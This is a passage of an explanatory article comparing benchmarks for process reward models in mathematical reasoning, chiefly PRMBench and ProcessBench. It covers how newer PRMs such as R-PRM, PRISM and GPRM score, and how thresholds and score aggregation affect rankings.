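The higher error rate accounts for all of Math-Shepherd's apparent improvement and about two-thirds of RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B's decline. It can't explain the Qwen PRM's rise, so that model did detect the inserted errors better in biology. It is unclear whether this is because the model understands biology or because those errors are more obvious. The improvement didn't extend to redundancy, where the model scored 42.8.

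### Does a high PRMScore predict better answers?

Song and colleagues tested whether PRMs that score well on PRMBench are also better at best-of-N selection, as they might be if the benchmark measures something useful. QwQ wrote eight solutions to each problem. Each PRM picked one by multiplying its step scores, and the team checked the final answer.

They compared the two rankings with Somers' D, which is roughly the share of all PRM pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

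The main text reports an average of −0.05 for seven PRMs, and the paper takes this inconsistency as a sign that best-of-N rewards solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues had shown directly that this happens, but −0.05 is weak evidence for it. Seven PRMs make only 21 pairs, so −0.05 means that just one more pair is in the opposite order than in the same order.

The appendix gives best-of-8 results for 13 PRMs on four benchmarks, three of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. Somers' D between these results and the PRMBench scores is 0.28. By the published averages, 48 pairs of PRMs are in the same order on both tests, 27 are in opposite orders and three are tied. Math-Shepherd is in ten of the 27 pairs in opposite orders, because it came last on PRMBench and third on best-of-8. Without it, Somers' D would be about 0.45.

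Math-Shepherd's two results are compatible because PRMScore depends on whether each step scores above or below a threshold, while best-of-8 depends only on which solution scores highest. A PRM that scores everything too low will flag many correct steps as wrong but can still rank solutions well. Math-Shepherd was also trained on labels for whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which is close to what best-of-8 measures.

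The PRMs' best-of-8 averages are also close together, from 82.6% to 84.4%, so small random differences could reorder many of them.

Every PRM beat a majority vote, which got 73.3%, by at least nine points. Something other than error detection probably explains much of this gain, because MetaMath-7B, the critic whose flags carried no information on PRMBench, beat the majority vote by eight points on a smaller set of 800 problems. The obvious way to check would be to look at how often a randomly chosen solution was right, but the appendix doesn't report this.

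## How does PRMBench compare with ProcessBench and later tests, and what have newer models scored?

The closest alternative to PRMBench is *ProcessBench*, which Alibaba's Qwen team released a month earlier, in December 2024. It contains mistakes that language models actually made. Experts labeled the solutions, but marked only the first error in each.

### How ProcessBench works

The Qwen team took problems from four existing test sets: 400 cases from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. In each set, half the solutions have the right final answer. The models divided their solutions into steps very unevenly, so the team had another language model re-divide them without changing the text.

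Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as free of errors. They had to pass an exam first, and they could consult a reference solution. Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8%. The filter makes the labels more reliable but removes the solutions hardest to judge, so a PRM may do worse in practice than on this test.

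The labels also show how often solutions with the right answer contain a wrong step. The rate was 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

To get credit for a faulty solution, a model has to identify the exact step where the first error occurs. To get credit for a fault-free one, it has to accept every step. The score for each set is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times A_{\text{faulty}} \times A_{\text{fault-free}}}{A_{\text{faulty}} + A_{\text{fault-free}}}$$

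ProcessBench's final score is the average of its F1 scores on four sets of problems. Each F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, and the share of fault-free solutions it accepts. On Omni-MATH, for example, Skywork-PRM-7B scored 14.0% and 41.9%, which gives an F1 of 21.0. PRMBench instead calculates F1 over individual steps.

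| | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,400 | 6,216 |
| Average steps per solution | 7.1 | 13.4 |
| Origin of the errors | Mistakes by 12 language models | Inserted by GPT-4o |
| Labels | Earliest error, agreed by three experts | Every step, mostly from GPT-4o's own lists |
| Kinds of error scored separately | None | Eight |
| Redundant steps | Not among the listed errors | Count as errors |
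| Score for passing every step | 0 | About 46 |

The ProcessBench guidelines describe four typical kinds of error: mathematical errors, logical errors, conceptual errors, and missing conditions or justifications that affect validity. The experts didn't record which kind they had found, because the Qwen team considered natural errors too hard to sort by type. PRMBench can score each error type separately only because the type was chosen before the error was inserted.

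PRMBench records how often a model identifies the first error, as Pisano and Navigli explain, but the PRMScore doesn't include this figure.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Three PRMs with almost identical scores on PRMBench are far apart on ProcessBench.

| PRM | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Pure-PRM-7B | 65.3 | About 57 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |

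The Skywork result is from the ProcessBench paper, and the Qwen result appears in a comparison in *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Both results match the averages of the four sets.

The most likely explanation is that false alarms lower scores much more on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. On PRMBench, Skywork-PRM-7B flags 42.7% of error steps and 11.5% of correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 30.7% and 4.6%, respectively, for the Qwen PRM. The Skywork PRM catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and the two nearly cancel out in PRMScore. On ProcessBench, a single false alarm makes the model's answer wrong if the solution has no errors or if the alarm comes before the real error.

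A rough calculation shows how quickly errors on individual steps add up. Fault-free OlympiadBench solutions have 8.7 steps on average. If a PRM passes each correct step with probability 0.885, independently of the others, it will accept about 35% of solutions that long. Skywork-PRM-7B actually accepted 31.9%. The same calculation gives 66% for the Qwen PRM, which actually accepted 85.5%. The independence assumption is clearly too simple, and it also underestimates Skywork's results on GSM8K, but the calculation matches the direction and much of the size of the gap.

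Using the same threshold on every subset of ProcessBench probably made Skywork's false alarms worse. Skywork's PRMs output a continuous score, so the ProcessBench team had to choose a threshold, and they picked the one that worked best on GSM8K. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 22.9 on OlympiadBench, where a lower threshold might have worked better.

ProcessBench's harder problems only partly explain why the two benchmarks give different results. PRMBench's problems come from MATH, and on ProcessBench's MATH set the Qwen PRM still leads Skywork-PRM-7B by 24 points. Redundancy explains a little of the difference, since Skywork-PRM-7B leads by 7.5 points on PRMBench's simplicity category, which has no counterpart in ProcessBench, and trails by 2.5 on soundness. ProcessBench may also favor the Qwen PRM, because the same team built both and Qwen models wrote most of the benchmark's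 solutions.

Both rankings are valid. The ProcessBench result is more useful for a developer who wants to find where a solution first fails, but ProcessBench doesn't test whether a PRM detects unnecessary steps.

### Scores since mid-2025

Newer PRMs have raised the highest PRMBench score by about six points, and nearly all of that increase came from one model family in November 2026.

| Model | Overall PRMScore | Simplicity | ProcessBench |
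|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for comparison | 65.5 | 52.1 | 73.5 |
| R-PRM-7B (2025) | 66.8 | 55.2 | 70.4 |
| PRISM (June 2026) | 68.0 | 58.0 | About 72 |
| Neuro-symbolic PRM (August 2026) | – | 58.0 | 74.2 |
| GPRM-4B (November 2026) | 73.9 | 65.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B (November 2026) | 74.6 | 67.2 | 75.8 |
| Human volunteers | 83.8 | 81.0 | – |

R-PRM writes an analysis of each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict. To train it, She et al. had a larger model analyse steps from PRM800K and kept the analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels. They then trained R-PRM to prefer analyses that led to correct verdicts. This second stage raised soundness from 66.4 to 71.2 but lowered simplicity from 58.7 to 55.2. The drop in simplicity makes sense if redundant steps aren't marked as errors in the training labels. R-PRM scores higher than the Qwen PRM on PRMBench but lower on ProcessBench.

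#### PRISM

PRISM is a training method designed to reduce positive bias. Agrawal and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained the PRM to score the better of two possible next steps for the same partial solution higher, instead of labeling each step separately. To get more pairs without new labels, they used later steps from the same solution as bad examples. For instance, the final answer to a quadratic equation may be true, but it doesn't follow from a partial solution that lacks the algebra.

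With PRISM, the share of error steps that the PRM missed fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of correct steps it wrongly flagged rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Because most steps are correct, PRISM raises about 70 more false alarms in every 1,000 PRMBench steps while catching roughly 35 more errors. PRMScore still rises by 2.5 points, but the same trade-off brings no improvement on ProcessBench. On OlympiadBench, PRISM located slightly more errors, but the share of fault-free solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%.

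Agrawal and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile because passing a bad solution does more damage than rejecting a good one. Suppose a share $p$ of sampled solutions is sound, and a yes-or-no judge passes a share $\alpha$ of the unsound ones and rejects a share $\beta$ of the sound ones. With enough samples, the chance that best-of-N picks a sound solution approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

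If the judge never passes an unsound solution, $\alpha$ is zero and the limit is 1, however many sound solutions it rejects. Their paper's conclusion that wrongful rejections merely slow the search down holds only in this case. Any realistic judge passes some unsound solutions, so a higher $\beta$ lowers its limit too. PRISM would still raise the limit from 58% to 65% if half the solutions were sound and the step-level error rates above applied to whole solutions.

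Training a small model with PRISM's rewards instead of the original PRM's gave mixed results. Its score on GSM8K was 42.5%, compared with 31.2% using the original PRM. It gained 1.6 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, but did slightly worse on two other sets.

PRISM's simplicity gain came mostly from circular logic, where its score rose from 55.0 to 63.7, while its redundancy score rose only from 49.1 to 52.3. This may be because the training pairs penalise steps that come in the wrong place, an error closer to circular reasoning than to redundancy.

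#### The neuro-symbolic PRM

Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, split the checking between a conventional program and a PRM. The program checks arithmetic, units and format. The PRM judges whether a step uses the right formula and the right quantities. The PRM's training examples include errors the program can't catch, such as swapping an initial velocity for a final velocity and then calculating everything correctly from there.

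The combined system scored 58.0 on simplicity, 73.0 on soundness and 77.3 on sensitivity. The main results don't include an overall score. Other PRMs' overall scores are usually within about a point of their average over the eight faulty sub-categories, so this system would probably score about 68 or 69 overall, close to PRISM.

Adding the program raised the simplicity score by 4.7 points, which is surprising because a redundant calculation normally passes an arithmetic check. The category scores have standard deviations of about one point, so many of the gaps between PRMs are too small to mean much. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. For example, its text gives 69.8 for an OlympiadBench result that its table lists as 68.9.

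#### GPRM

GPRM-14B, described in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), scored 74.6, which appears to be the highest published PRMScore. Unlike a conventional PRM, when judging a step it takes as input its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the full text of the later ones. It then writes an analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it serves the problem's goal, and whether it is correct in itself.

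The check against the goal is close to a test for redundancy, and GPRM improved most on simplicity. GPRM-14B scored 69.5 on redundant steps, compared with 49.0 for the Qwen PRM and 68.5 for Gemini-2.0-thinking. This supports the view that earlier PRMs ignored redundancy because nobody had trained them to look for it. GPRM made less progress elsewhere. It scored 64.8 on circular logic, barely above Gemini's 63.8, and 65.9 on missing conditions.

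Removing parts of the input lowered scores much more on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. Without the later steps, an early version of GPRM-4B lost 16.0 points on ProcessBench and 1.3 on PRMBench. Without the record of its earlier verdicts, it lost 11.2 and 3.1. The later steps therefore don't explain most of GPRM's lead on PRMBench. Needing them is also a practical problem when a PRM has to guide a solution as a model writes it, because the model must first finish every candidate solution. This used 71.7% more tokens in the team's test.

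A more serious reason to be careful with GPRM's record is that its training data resembled PRMBench. The data included correct solutions into which a language model had inserted errors, which is essentially how Song and colleagues made PRMBench. GPRM's second training stage also used PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's original solutions. GPRM may therefore have learned to recognise inserted errors in particular. Consistent with this, GPRM-4B beats the Qwen PRM by 8.4 points on PRMBench but by only 0.8 on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural.

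#### Newer general models

No model in these papers reaches the human volunteers' score of 83.8, but the papers don't include current frontier models. The GPRM paper, written in November 2026, still compares its PRM with GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0. The claim that trained PRMs have overtaken general models on PRMBench therefore applies only to general models from 2024 and early 2025.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies PRMBench's approach and scoring formula to medical reasoning. GPT-5.4 led the critic models with 75.4, followed by GPT-5.2 with 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 73.7. These scores aren't comparable with PRMBench scores because the subject and errors differ, but they show that newer general models can still fall well short of a perfect score on this kind of test.

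### How much depends on the threshold

Some of the gains above are no larger than the effect of changing a threshold. She et al. compared R-PRM with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on the same human labels, using a threshold of 0.5 for both. R-PRM scored 66.8 and the other PRM scored 58.3. Their appendix shows that the other PRM would gain 8.2 points at its best threshold, which would bring it to about 66.5, almost level with R-PRM.

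The 66.5 figure is optimistic because it uses the threshold that scored best on the test itself. R-PRM also has the advantage that its score hardly changes with the threshold, so users don't need labelled examples to set one. But this doesn't show that R-PRM is much better at telling error steps from correct ones.

PRISM had a better tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms than the original PRM across a range of thresholds, so its improvement probably doesn't come only from the choice of threshold. It is less clear how much of its 2.5-point gain would remain if both models used their best threshold.

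Scores for the same model can also vary between papers. GenPRM-7B, a PRM that writes out its reasoning, scores 67.4 in GPRM's results and 50.5 in PRISM's. In the lower-scoring run, it flagged nearly half of all correct steps, so a different threshold or prompt could explain the gap. GPRM's table also gives Gemini-2.0-thinking 70.3, although Song and colleagues reported 68.8. Both the R-PRM and the neuro-symbolic papers use Skywork-PRM-7B's results from before the revision. A ranking assembled from several papers can therefore contain errors much larger than the differences it is meant to show.

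### Later benchmarks

Several later benchmarks test what PRMBench leaves out. Socratic-PRMBench groups errors by six patterns of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or verifying a result, so it shows where in the reasoning process a PRM fails. ToolPRMBench tests PRMs on agents that use tools, where a step is an action rather than a line of mathematics.

Scores on PRMBench-V, which covers reasoning about images, have a correlation of 0.86 with the gains from using PRMs to improve a model's answers. PRMBench scores were much more weakly related to best-of-8 results, although Song and colleagues used a different statistic. If the image result holds up, the weak relationship may come from the models and tasks they compared rather than from step-level testing in general.

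*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) examines how developers combine step scores into one score for a solution. Zheng took sets of 32 solutions to the same problem, deleted a necessary step from a copy of one solution, and replaced another solution in the set with that copy. He then checked whether the selected solution changed.

Multiplying step scores makes such a change more likely, because it favours shorter solutions. Deleting one of ten steps that each score 0.95 raises the product from 0.60 to 0.63 if the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean stays at 0.95, because it takes the tenth root of the product for ten steps and the ninth root for nine.

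Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the selection changed 9.65 percentage points more often when step scores were multiplied than when their geometric mean was used. The product was less stable in all 14 combinations, and statistically significantly so in 11. The difference was small for the Qwen PRM, and on the unedited solutions the two methods chose nearly the same number of right answers (447 of 500 each on GSM8K, and 372 against 369 on MATH-500). Song and colleagues multiplied step scores in their best-of-8 comparison, so those results depend partly on a method that can give a solution a higher score for leaving out a necessary step.
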